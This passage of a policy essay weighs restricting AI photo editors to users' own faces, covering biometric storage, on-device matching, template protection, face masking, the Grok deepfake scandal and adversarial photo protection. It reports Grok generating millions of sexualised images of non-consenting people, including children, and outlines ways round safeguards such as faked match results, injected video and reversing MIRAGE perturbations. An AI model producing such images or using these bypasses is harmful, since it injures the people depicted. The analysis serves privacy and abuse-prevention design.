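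According to *Introducing selfie for sign-in* (Gronberg and Forszt, 2026), Google encrypts the selfie videos it stores. Encryption protects them from someone who copies the files without the key, but not from someone who takes over the account of an employee with permission to view them. PPC Land notes that Google doesn't specify who inside the company can view the decrypted videos. Google also doesn't specify whether it stores the video, a template or both.

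### One face, several uses

Even if a recording of someone's face is never stolen, the company that holds it may find new uses for it. Google, for example, already uses its selfie videos for several purposes.

Gronberg and Forszt promise in their announcement of selfie sign-in that Google uses the video only for signing in, unless the user opts to share it for other purposes through a setting called "Improve Google services". Ruth might record a video because she is afraid of losing her email, but if she turns this setting on, Google may use the video and related data to help develop facial recognition, age estimation and other checks based on physical features or movement.

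Google at least leaves the setting off unless the user selects it, and she can change her mind. Spain's data protection authority fined Yoti 950,000 euros in March 2026. PPC Land reports that 200,000 euros of this was for using pre-ticked boxes to get consent to research and development.

It is less clear whether the option can also apply to avatar recordings. Google says it covers videos submitted for signing in or for access to additional services and features, and doesn't mention avatars there. In June 2026, Google's instructions for deleting a Gemini avatar sent users to the general "Selfie video" page, which also contains the option. Newer instructions send them to a separate "Recordings for your avatar" page. Separate pages make it easier to tell which rules apply to which recording, but they don't show whether Google stores the recordings separately.

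Someone who has recorded both a sign-in video and an avatar has given Google two videos of the same face, under different rules. Google may use the sign-in video for face matching but has promised not to use the avatar video for identification.

Google also uses selfie videos to verify that someone hasn't violated its policies, but it doesn't explain how. One way would be to compare the person's face with videos of people it has banned. Google says it may keep videos of rule-breakers longer to enforce its policies, but it doesn't say that it compares new users with those videos.

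Deletion can also be slow or cause users to lose access to features. When a user deletes a selfie video, Google removes it "after a period of time", which it doesn't define. YouTube creators who delete their verification before building enough channel history lose access to advanced features. If they don't delete it, Google does so within two years, and usually within a few months of their building that history.

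A photo editor could avoid most of this by using the enrolment recording only to check faces, and asking separately before using it for anything else. If Ruth declined, the editor should work as before. Otherwise she could edit her own photos only by letting the company reuse her face, and her consent would hardly be free.

### The loss of anonymous use

People can use Gemini while signed out, and Google then doesn't associate the data with an account. A Gemini avatar requires a paid plan, which also creates a payment record. An editor for photos of oneself could require less, but Ruth would have little anonymity even under a nickname if her account contained a video of her face.

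Many of the people who lose out would have used the editor as an own-face rule intends. Someone who is thinking about changing gender and hasn't told anyone might want to see how they could look. A woman who has left a violent partner might want to change her appearance in a profile picture without letting a company store a recording of her face and voice. Neither threatens anyone else, but both have to give up more privacy than someone who only wants to brighten a holiday photo.

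They may also turn to an editor without checks. It wouldn't ask for a face scan, but it might keep their photos longer or train on them, so a strict rule could push some of the most vulnerable users towards services that protect them less.

Anonymity can harm other people. A service without accounts can't easily ban someone who makes humiliating pictures of a classmate, and the classmate is less likely to find out who made them. As a compromise, a service could let anyone change colours or remove a crease without enrolling, and ask for a face scan only before edits that change a person's appearance. People who want to see themselves as another gender would still lose their anonymity.

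## Checking a face while keeping less data

A face check compares two templates, but the company that runs the editor doesn't have to store or compare them. Ruth's phone could do both. The company could also store her template in a form that is little use to a thief, or accept a portrait that her government has signed instead of a photo of her passport.

### Matching on the phone

In the simplest design, the phone creates and stores Ruth's template when she enrols. When she picks a photo to edit, the phone computes a second template from it, compares the two and sends the service a yes or a no. Someone who broke into the service would find no templates there and would have to attack phones one at a time.

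People already use on-device matching to unlock their phones. Apple stores Face ID templates in a protected part of the iPhone called the secure enclave, according to Biometric Update's *Apple adds limited facial unlock to foldable iPhone without Face ID*. An app for editing photos of oneself would need different software, because unlocking compares the template with a live face, but the app has to compare it with a photo that may be years old.

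Some age checks also analyse the face on the phone and send only the outcome to another company. Help Net Security's *Incode brings on-device processing to age estimation for privacy-focused verification* (2026) describes a tool that estimates age and checks liveness on the device, then sends the result with some metadata for detecting tampering. Incode claims that neither it nor its customers have any technical way to see the face. In February 2026 Discord began requiring its partners to run facial age estimation entirely on the device, and EFF (2026) reports that Persona, one of the first partners, didn't meet this requirement. Age estimation is easier than enforcing an own-face rule, because it doesn't matter whose face it is and nobody has to enrol.

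### One photo through two designs

Suppose Ruth asks two editors to put mountains behind her in the beach photo. The first matches faces on its server, and the second matches them on her phone.

The first editor receives the photo and compares the faces itself. With the second, Ruth's phone compares the faces and sends the photo with a digitally signed confirmation that they match. The signature has to cover a hash of the photo as well as the answer. Otherwise, Ruth could get a confirmation for a selfie and attach it to a picture of her classmate.

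She then tries the classmate's photo, and both editors refuse it. The table lists what each party holds afterwards, assuming both editors deleted the enrolment recording once they had a template.

| | Server match: phone | Server match: service | On-device match: phone | On-device match: service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's template | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beach photo and edited picture | Yes | Yes, until it deletes them | Yes | Yes, until it deletes them |
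| Outcome for the beach photo | No | Similarity score | Similarity score, if saved | Signed yes |
| Classmate's photo | Yes | Received, then deleted if the service keeps its promise | Yes | Never received |
| Classmate's template | No | Computed, then deleted on the same condition | Computed, then deleted | Never received |

The classmate gains most from the on-device design. Software still analyses her face without her consent, but it runs on the phone of someone who already has the picture, and the company never receives it.

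Ruth gains less than the first row suggests, because the service needs her beach photo to edit it and can recompute her template for as long as it keeps the photo.

### Stopping users from faking a yes

On-device matching runs the check on a device controlled by the person it is supposed to restrain. If Colin could alter the app so that it always reported a match, he could edit photos of anybody.

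The usual answer is a security chip that holds a signing key and uses it only for unmodified software. The European Union is building something similar into its digital identity wallets, apps that carry official identity data. Its rules, published on EUR-Lex, require a secure cryptographic device to manage each wallet's critical data. The company or agency that provides a wallet must also issue signed proof for each copy of the app, and can revoke that proof later.

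Signed software can still receive false video, so enrolment needs its own defence against injection. According to Biometric Update's *New Incode age estimation tool processes biometrics on-device*, Incode looks for signs of injection on its server, using metadata from the phone. Some data about the session therefore leaves the phone, although the face stays on it.

Another company, Shufti, splits the analysis between the phone and a server. The phone runs the first layers of the AI model and encrypts the intermediate numbers, and the server finishes the calculation. According to Biometric Update's *Shufti patents split-inference age assurance with on-device biometrics*, this makes the result harder to manipulate on the phone. But the server receives numbers derived from the face, and it would help to know how much someone could learn from them. Biometric Update's *Apple adds facial age estimation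 to iOS as age assurance laws spread* reports that the models for Apple's age check also run in both places, on the device and in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and that Apple says it deletes the selfies after processing.

Phones also differ in how well they recognise faces. Apple's foldable Duo has no room for the Face ID sensors, so a test version of its software unlocks the phone with an ordinary camera. Apple warns users that this is less secure and doesn't accept it for Apple Pay or saved passkeys. Samsung's Galaxy phones have a similar restriction, while recent Google Pixels meet Android's highest standard. An editor that relied on the phone's face recognition would have to exclude many phones or accept weaker checks.

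### Templates that a service can cancel

A service that keeps templates on its server can at least make them replaceable. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) explains the three main requirements of the international standard ISO/IEC 24745. Irreversibility means nobody can feasibly recover the original template from the protected one. Unlinkability means nobody can match a person's protected templates across services. Renewability means a service can issue a new template after a theft, much as it would reset a password.

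The three-number templates from the matching example show how cancelling can work. Ruth's enrolled template was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and her new photo gave (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose the editor's secret rule is to move the last number to the front, then change the sign of the number now at the end. The templates become (0, 0.6, −0.8) and (0, 0.8, −0.6). Their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, the same as before, so the editor still recognises her.

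If a thief takes the protected template, the editor can switch to a new rule, such as reversing the order of the numbers. Ruth's photo now becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8). Its similarity to the stolen template is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, far below the threshold of 0.7.

A thief who also stole the secret rule could undo it, so this toy version isn't irreversible. Practical schemes discard information. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) describes a smart card that compares faces and returns only a decision. The scheme shortens the template, rotates it differently for each application, and stores only whether each resulting number is positive or negative.

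They tested it on 412 celebrity photos of 55 people. At a setting that accepted 1% of pairs showing different people, it recognised only about 84% of genuine pairs. A photo editor with those rates would turn away about one owner in six and still accept far more strangers than the algorithms NIST tests. The sample is small and celebrity photos are harder to match than border photos, but the result is a reason to check how much protecting a template reduces accuracy. *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) lists preserving performance as a fourth property such templates should have.

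Cancelling a template is also more trouble than resetting a password, because the card's users have to enrol again when the operator changes the rotation.

Template protection doesn't change what data leaves the phone or what an honest service learns. Ruth still has to trust the company to store the secret rule separately from the templates.

### Comparing templates without decrypting them

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Cosine similarity, which can be used to compare two faces, consists mostly of adding and multiplying, so a server can compute it on encrypted data. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. At enrolment, the system encrypts the user's template and the server stores it. When the user's device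 later sends a second encrypted template, the server compares the two and returns an encrypted result. Early systems returned the similarity score, while newer ones return only a yes or a no.

The server shouldn't have the decryption key, because someone who broke in could use it to read every template. Rahimi and colleagues therefore assume the key stays with the device that took the new picture. This is awkward for an own-face rule, because if Ruth's phone decrypts the answer, the service has to trust her phone to pass it on correctly, just as it does with on-device matching. An independent company could hold the key instead, but Ruth would have to trust it not to share the key with the service.

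Rahimi and colleagues found that even when a template is encrypted, someone who can make enough verification attempts may be able to reconstruct the enrolled face from the yes-or-no answers alone. Limiting attempts, which already makes sense for liveness checks, is useful here too.

Encrypted comparison would protect Ruth's stored template from a thief, but the editor would still need to see the beach photo. The method seems better suited to services that only compare faces. Researchers are also working on encrypted searches of whole databases, in papers such as *IDFace* (2025) and *BioZKFHE* (2026). A service might search this way for duplicate enrolments without reading anybody's template, but encryption wouldn't reduce the false matches that make such searches difficult.

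### A portrait signed by a government

A digital credential is a record that an issuer has signed so that anyone can detect changes to it. If the record includes a portrait, Ruth can show a service what she looks like without photographing her passport. The international standard for mobile driving licences, ISO 18013-5, requires a portrait, and EU wallets can include one.

Suppose Ruth's editor requests the portrait from her wallet. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1731 de la Comisión* (2026) requires the wallet to warn her that she is about to share biometric data, and she must explicitly confirm. She can share the portrait without the rest of her record, so the editor need not receive her name. The editor checks the signature and compares the portrait with a live scan.

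The editor then has to trust the government that issued the record and the maker of the wallet. An attacker would need to get into Ruth's wallet and also pass the live scan, or deceive the officials who issued the record. The signature doesn't correct a bad source, so if the portrait came from a passport with a morphed photo, the government would have signed the morph.

The regulation forbids a service from keeping the portrait unless the service needs it for identification or authentication under data protection law, or another law provides for keeping it. An editor could store nothing and ask for the portrait again before each edit, but Ruth would have to approve every request. Her approval is only a technical safeguard, and the company still needs a separate legal basis for using her face.

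Few editors could rely on wallets now. Member states must offer them by 24 December 2026, but El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reports that only Italy, Greece and Denmark said in October that they were ready. Six other countries had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria admitted it would be late. In November the Commission's public list showed no certified wallet, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*. A company that isn't registered in a member state can't sign up to request data, which would exclude many American editors.

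The portrait may also be missing. Governments agreed in June that each country could decide whether to let users leave it out, and it can't become part of the mandatory record before 11 August 2028. Digital rights groups wanted a firmer right to refuse. Thomas Lohninger of Epicenter.works told Biometric Update (*EUDI Wallet biometric compromise draws privacy concerns*) that people may feel pressured to hand over their portraits. That pressure seems more serious when an employer asks for the portrait than when a photo editor does, provided people can edit their photos elsewhere.

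Signed records create their own privacy risk. According to a study for Germany's consumer federation, described in Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*, services could pool the signed data they receive and follow one person from service to service. Even if Ruth opened her editing account under a nickname, services could still trace her through her credential.

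### Hiding the face from the editor

All of these designs leave the editor with a readable photo of Ruth's face. *PRIVATEEDIT* (Tamboli, Punyamoorty and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding the face from the editor and putting it back after the edit.

Software on the user's device locates about 468 points on the face and draws a boundary around the eyes, nose, cheeks and mouth, with a small margin. It covers everything inside the boundary and sends the masked picture to a remote editor with the user's editing instruction. The hair, clothes and background remain visible to the remote editor, which makes the edit and fills the gap with an invented face. The device then finds the matching points on the invented face, bends the original face to fit over it and blends the edges.

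This suits edits to everything around the face. Ruth could add her mountains, a new jacket or probably a new haircut. She couldn't use it to add make-up or change her expression, because the device would paste her original face over the change. She also has to face the camera, and the edit can't turn her head or move the viewpoint. If the new scene has strong light from one side, the shadows on her face may look wrong.

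Tamboli and colleagues tested the method on 100 front-facing celebrity photos, asking OpenAI's image service for a professional headshot. They measured how similar each face was to the original and how well the picture followed the instruction. Higher is better in both columns.

| Picture | Similarity to the original face | Fit with the instruction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original photo | 1.00 | 0.25 |
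| Ordinary edit with the face visible | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Masked edit with the invented face | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Masked edit with the original face restored | 0.77 | 0.29 |

The restored face scores well largely because it is the original face. The score of 0.39 for ordinary edits is more surprising, and fits the Marie Claire writer's complaint about her altered features. Ten people who rated the pictures out of five found ordinary edits slightly better blended (4.88 against 4.72) and restored faces slightly truer to the person (4.96 against 4.72), but ten raters are too few to settle such small differences.

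Fitting and blending add little processing time. They took under 25 milliseconds on an Apple M2 chip, but that was for a 512 by 512 pixel picture, much smaller than a normal phone photo.

To test privacy, the researchers asked Gemini, Grok and LLaMA to guess people's traits from the masked pictures. They scored the guesses with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect guesses. Masking lowered the score for spotting moustaches from 0.88 to 0.36, and for beards from 0.87 to 0.50. Gender was still easy to guess, at 0.84, because hair and clothes remained visible. Users can choose a smaller mask, but this reveals more. When the mask ratio was reduced from 1 to 0.6, similarity to the original face rose from 0.77 to 0.83, but the score for spotting brown eyes rose from 0.21 to 0.58.

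These tests don't show whether a friend could recognise the person in a masked picture. Tamboli and colleagues argue that no facial identity reaches the editor, but they exclude other clues from this claim, such as a tattoo or a familiar living room, which could still identify the person.

PRIVATEEDIT protects the uploader's face from the remote editor, but it doesn't show that the face is the uploader's. Colin could mask his colleague's face, have the editor put her in a scene she would hate and restore her real face on his own phone. The remote editor would never receive her face, so it couldn't match it or run it through a filter for famous faces. PRIVATEEDIT suggests that hiding the face also reduces deepfakes. Hiding it stops the editing company from misusing the face, but the user still has the face and can misuse it.

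An editor could combine masking with on-device matching. Ruth's phone would first compare the photo with her template, then mask the face and send the masked photo with a signed confirmation that they match. The service would have evidence that the face was hers without seeing it. This design would still depend on the phone's security, and it would work only for edits that don't change the face.

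### Which designs are in use

ByteDance's check for Seedance matches still photos with a verified face on its servers, but Seedance produces video. Phones routinely use on-device face matching to unlock, and age checks increasingly use on-device face analysis. Mobile driving licences use signed portraits, and Europe's digital identity wallets are only now becoming available.

The protected templates, encrypted comparisons and PRIVATEEDIT described above come from research papers. PRIVATEEDIT is the easiest to try on still photos because its code is public and it doesn't require cooperation from the remote editing service. Photo-editing companies may use some of these designs without publicising them.

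### What a service can't investigate

If Ruth discovers that somebody has enrolled her face on another phone, a service that keeps no templates can't search for the account. It also can't recognise returning banned users or detect that an account has changed faces. Colin could enrol his own face on one phone, then fool the liveness check on a second with a synthetic video of a colleague, and the service would receive a valid confirmation from both.

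Ruth might still find the account through one of its pictures if the service marks its output with a hidden code. Staff could then freeze the account and ask its holder for a new live scan. An impostor who fooled the check once might do so again, but one who refused the scan would lose the account. This works only after Ruth has seen a picture, and some of the harm may have happened by then.

The service could instead keep an encrypted copy of each template and give the key to an independent body, which would decrypt a single copy when somebody complained. That would help staff judge a dispute over a known account, but it wouldn't support routine searches for duplicates, and it would create a store of templates that a thief could try to steal or a court could demand.

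How much data a service keeps could depend on what the account can do. If someone only changes the backgrounds of her own photos, it seems enough to match her face on her device and delete uploads promptly. If she wants to let other people use her likeness, an impostor could do much more damage, so the service has a better reason to ask to keep an encrypted template of her face.

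## Does limiting people to their own face prevent harm?

Every version of the face check costs users some time and privacy, so an own-face rule has to prevent enough harm to justify it. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The worst edits show someone other than the uploader.
2. The checks can tell the uploader's face from other people's.
3. People whom the service blocks don't simply use another tool.
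4. The loss to honest users is acceptable.

The argument depends on all four. A perfect face check, for example, would prevent no harm if everyone it blocked made the same picture in another app.

### Whom the worst edits show

The best evidence comes from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked it to undress people in photos, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) explains that they needed only a picture and a few words.

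The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. Grok posted them in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classified 12,995 as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's estimate for sexualised images of children as 23,000. This estimate must come from about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

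Many of the 3 million images that CCDH counted as sexualised may not have shown nudity. Its definition included sexual positions, bodily fluids and revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

Most of the people shown seem to have been women who weren't famous. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women. About 6% showed public figures, so a filter that protects famous people would have done little for the rest.

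These counts don't show how many of the people had agreed. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or try to determine consent. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves. Elon Musk, who controls X, reposted bikini pictures of himself and of Bill Gates. But even if two thirds of the 3 million images showed the person who asked, an invented person or someone who had agreed, a million would still show real people who had not agreed.

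Canada's privacy commissioner investigated whether the companies had obtained "valid consent" to use personal information for deepfakes, according to Karadeglija's *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation* (2026). He concluded in June that the Grok deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law, as BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reports.

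The first premise therefore looks sound for sexual images, with one important exception. An own-face rule would allow a fifteen-year-old who passed every check to ask for a nude picture of herself, perhaps because somebody was pressuring her to send one. The rule also would not stop a man from adding bruises to a photo of his own face to support a false insurance claim.

### What xAI changed

xAI's response did not involve checking whose face was in a photo. On 8 and 9 January, X limited Grok's image feature to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* notes that the block applied to all users, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

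The block had gaps. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that on X it covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok Assistant, and that people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make swimwear pictures the next morning. Engadget found reports that the standalone Grok app was still undressing people in photos. *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*, from Tom's Guide, says that in February Reuters got Grok to make sexualised images even after stating in the prompt that the subjects had not consented.

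Most regulators have not reached a decision. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation on 12 January. By mid-October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had made no provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can't investigate the standalone Grok app for producing illegal images because the Act doesn't cover images generated that way, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in December. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which owns X and xAI, accusing it of misleading the public about Grok's safety.

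### Whether the checks can tell people apart

An own-face rule would probably have blocked most of these requests. At the middle setting in the matching example, 3 million attempts to edit photos of strangers would produce about 30 false matches. Relatives, borrowed phones and false enrolments would let more attempts through. If 5% of the attempts succeeded, users would still have made 150,000 pictures in 11 days. That would have left many victims, but there would have been 95% fewer pictures than without the rule.

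This estimate assumes that the company runs the check everywhere. When X restricted its editor in January, it protected one route and left another open, and a company could easily do the same with identity checks.

### Google Vids and the unchecked route

Google Vids is a video editor in Google's office software. Users who wanted to appear in a video as themselves used to need a Gemini avatar, which required a face scan and voice recording. Mehta (2026), in *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*, reports that Google added a shorter route on 3 November. The user selects "Upload image", reads advice on choosing a picture and uploads a single photo, which Vids enhances and turns into an avatar.

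Mehta lists no step that checks whether the photo shows the account holder, whether a live person is taking part, or whether the subject has agreed. Even if Ruth had refused to share her Gemini avatar with Colin, he could apparently have uploaded her profile picture to Vids and used her likeness to present his slides.

The photo route limits users to Google's existing voices, so Colin could use Ruth's face but not her voice. In practice, the longer recording therefore protects her voice much better than her face.

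On 17 November, Google (2026) announced that anyone could make a personal avatar in Vids for free from a selfie and a voice recording. If Google captures both live and runs a liveness check, it has evidence that a real person took part, but not that this person owns the account. If it accepts a saved selfie, the face is no better verified than in the photo route.

Even a strict selfie check wouldn't protect Ruth from a user who can upload her photo instead. Google first offered photo uploads to Workspace users and planned to add subscribers to its AI plans. It can at least trace these people through an employer or a payment, which may discourage some of them from uploading someone else's photo.

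Keeping an unchecked route can make sense if it allows much less than the checked one, as Sora's did for photos uploaded under an attestation. Vids' unchecked route allows less with the voice, but both of its routes produce a video of a recognisable person talking. Honest users may even prefer the unchecked route because, as Mehta notes, they can create a different look from each photo. Vids turns still photos into video, so the makers of a still-photo editor would have to decide separately what its unchecked route may do.

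### Do blocked people go elsewhere?

Someone who can't edit Ruth's photo in one app can use a "nudify" site, which is made to undress people in photos. The EU banned such tools from 2 December 2026. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular sites still accessible in the EU that day. The first day is too early to judge the ban, but a blocked user would not have had to search for long that day.

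Other people can use an open model, which anybody can download and run on their own computer. No company receives the photo, so none can check it. In its tests of photo protection, *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the most potent way around the safeguards of commercial editors, but notes that commercial editors produce much better pictures. The extra work and poorer results would probably put off a classmate with five spare minutes, but not an organised seller.

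Judging by the Grok figures, many people don't seem to go to this trouble. Nudify sites existed before December 2025, yet The New York Times reports that within days Grok's images surpassed the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Grok should have made little difference if everyone who wanted such pictures had already been using other tools. Putting an easy tool in a popular app seems to have led to abuse that would not otherwise have happened, so a restriction should prevent some of it.

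This evidence is indirect. Pictures that people made on nudify sites and kept private wouldn't appear in a public collection, so the comparison may overstate Grok's share. People who acquired the habit on Grok might also look for a replacement, even if they wouldn't have sought out such a tool before. A proper test would count abuse across many services before and after a restriction. CCDH's sample covers one service and ends before the block of 14 January, so it can't show whether total abuse changed.

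Limiting people to their own face would have some benefit even if most of those it blocked moved to other tools. If 80% of the people behind 3 million images moved and made just as many, there would still be 600,000 fewer images. Those who moved would also lose the audience on X, where Grok posted its pictures and the victim's friends and colleagues might see them. Someone with an open model has to find a place to publish the images.

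How many people switch to other tools depends partly on whether they can find them. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that, on the day the EU's ban began, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were stopping the spread of nudify apps. If app stores and search engines limit their spread effectively, an own-face rule at a large photo-editing service will prevent more harm. But national enforcement is patchy. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators for the AI Act 15 months after the deadline.

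### What honest users lose

An own-face rule blocks edits based on who is in the photo, whether or not the edit is harmful. The table lists some honest uses the rule would block, along with possible exceptions.

| Honest use | Why the rule blocks it | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a photo of living relatives | Their faces aren't on the account | A permission from each relative who can enrol |
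| Restoring a photo of a dead relative | The subject can't enrol | Repairs that leave the face unchanged |
| Hiding a witness's face in a news photo | The witness isn't the uploader | Edits that only make a face unrecognisable |
| Satire about a politician | The politician would refuse permission | Obvious cartoons |
| A film whose producer has an actor's signed release | The release isn't a face scan | One scan by the actor, or a reviewed release |
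| Editing one's own photos without a suitable phone or document | The uploader can't enrol | Enrolment with help from staff |
| Editing one's own photos after facial surgery | The new face doesn't match the old photos | A second template, or human review |

A rule limiting people to their own face can harm someone it is meant to protect. For example, a newspaper might want to replace a witness's face with an invented one so that nobody can recognise her. The rule would block this edit unless she gave the editing company a recording of her face, and a frightened witness has good reason not to. An exception for edits that hide a face seems easy to justify, but the service would have to check that the new face didn't belong to somebody else.

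Satire is harder to accommodate because its targets rarely agree to it. Requiring consent would let politicians block satire of themselves. Allowing obvious cartoons would preserve much of the genre. It wouldn't cover realistic satire, but there is more reason to restrict that because viewers can mistake it for a real photo.

A contract that names the scenes and the fee may give a film producer better evidence of consent than any app collects, but the software can't verify the signature. ByteDance asks the actor to complete one scan, which is reasonable for a lead, tedious for 200 extras, and impossible for an actor who has died since signing the release. A service could instead let a known business upload its releases and accept liability for any that are false. This is still an attestation, but it comes from an identifiable company that could lose money if it is false.

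Identity checks stop some people from editing their own photos. A person whose only phone has a broken camera can't enrol, and neither can someone without a passport if the service requires one. Face matching also rejects people from some groups more often than others. These users have done nothing to anybody else, so excluding them is harder to justify than making Colin ask Ruth for permission.

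We can make a rough estimate of the tradeoff from the matching example. Of a million uploads, 900,000 showed the uploader, and the middle setting refused 9,000 of them. The other 100,000 showed someone else. Suppose the people in 5,000 of those would object to the edit and the people in the other 95,000 would be pleased or indifferent. The rule then refuses about 104,000 harmless edits to stop about 5,000 harmful ones, a ratio of about 21 to 1. If users could get permission for half of the 95,000, the ratio would fall to about 11 to 1.

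Whether 21 harmless refusals are too many for each harmful edit prevented depends on the harm. Most people would give up making a birthday card or two to stop someone from undressing a stranger in a photo, but they might not do so to stop someone from changing the stranger's hair. The service could also stop most sexual edits with a content filter, which would refuse far fewer harmless edits. If 1,000 of the 5,000 harmful edits were sexual and a filter already caught them, the own-face rule would prevent only the other 4,000, with 26 harmless refusals for each.

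The case for an own-face rule therefore depends on harmful edits that a filter can't recognise, such as ones showing Ruth holding a party's placard or crying at work. These can do real damage, but they are milder on average than the pictures that caused the Grok scandal. I find the fourth premise the least convincing if the rule applies to every edit. It is much more convincing if the rule covers only realistic edits that change what a person is doing or wearing, and permissions are available for friends and family.

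### Alternatives on the same four premises

A service can ban certain kinds of edits no matter who is in the photo. People can alter their photos before posting them so that AI editors won't edit them. Platforms can also look for fakes after someone publishes them.

| | Own-face rule | Ban on kinds of edit | Protected photos | Likeness detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Edits of other people | Forbidden edits of anyone | Edits of photos the owner has protected | Published fakes of enrolled people |
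| What the software must recognise | Whose face it is | What the edit shows | Nothing, but it must misread the photo | Faces in everything the platform scans |
| How people avoid it | Another editor or a false enrolment | Another editor or an innocent-looking request | An unprotected photo or an open model | Publishing elsewhere |
| Cost to honest users | Face scans and many refusals | Few refusals | Work for each photo | A face scan and an identity check for those who enrol |

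### Banning kinds of edit

The clearest legal example is the EU's new ban on AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban does not apply if the person has given consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

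A provider breaks the law if its system is meant to make forbidden pictures. It also breaks the law if the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably. A general photo editor isn't illegal merely because someone could misuse it. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, list safeguards such as filtering outputs, training the model to refuse and detecting abuse. William Fry's examples don't include checking whose face is in the photo. They do include usage restrictions, but the firm thinks a provider would struggle to show that its terms alone were adequate. The fine can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

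An own-face check could help a service that wanted to use the consent exception, for instance to let adults make nude pictures of themselves. But a match wouldn't show that the person had agreed freely. Refusing these edits to everyone is safer, needs no face scan and also covers the fifteen-year-old. Adults who are refused can use another tool for pictures that affect only themselves.

It is hard to decide which images the ban covers. A realistic edit that puts a clothed woman in a bikini may show neither intimate parts nor a sexual act, so many of the images CCDH counted might fall outside it. The recitals also exclude cartoon-like and physically impossible images. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. If a service bans bikini edits, as X did, it will also refuse a woman who wants to see how a swimsuit would look on her before she buys it.

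A ban on certain kinds of edit is only as effective as its enforcement, as Reuters' February test of Grok showed. Like the own-face rule, it can push users to nudify sites. But honest users don't have to do anything extra unless they request an edit close to a banned one.

### Protecting photos before anyone uploads them

MIRAGE, the method that Nasery and colleagues propose, uses the filters that commercial editors already run on uploaded photos. It makes small changes to a harmless photo so that the filter misclassifies it as prohibited and the editor blocks it, whatever edit the user requests.

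The owner can't inspect the filters, so the software practises on public models that also turn pictures into lists of numbers. It collects examples of forbidden content, usually sexual, and adjusts the photo until its numbers resemble theirs:

maximise Σᵢ φᵢ(x + δ, T), with no change in δ larger than B

Here x is the photo, δ is the set of changes to its pixels and T is the set of forbidden examples. For each public model i, φᵢ is the average cosine similarity between the changed photo and the examples in T, the same measure that face matching uses. B limits the size of the changes. In the main tests, each colour value could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Larger changes protect the photo better but become visible.

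In June 2026 tests of the method, image editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI each refused to edit more than 88% of the protected photos. Older methods, which try to spoil the edited picture instead of triggering a refusal, worked on the open model they were designed for but rarely on the commercial editors.

The protection survives ordinary handling fairly well. Compressing a photo, halving its size or taking a screenshot made no difference, though a square crop with some sharpening, like a social media preview, reduced refusals by OpenAI's editor to about 72%. People who know about the method can weaken it further. When the researchers used public models to reverse the changes, Google's and xAI's editors refused only six of 48 photos (12.5%). However, the reversal damaged the pictures, and an automated judge no longer identified them as the same person. The protection doesn't work against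 open editors, because they have no filter to trigger.

Having many photos online also weakens this protection. If each protected photo has a 12% chance of getting through and Ruth has posted ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, assuming the photos fail independently. Her friends may also post unprotected pictures of her. Companies can also change their filters without notice, so photos she protected in June may no longer be protected in December.

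MIRAGE lets Ruth act without waiting for the editing company, and nobody has to store her face template. Other people can still edit photos of themselves, because only her pictures contain the changes. But like an opt-out, it leaves the work to the potential victim. It would also block a friend she had allowed to edit the photo, unless she sent him the original.

### Finding fakes after publication

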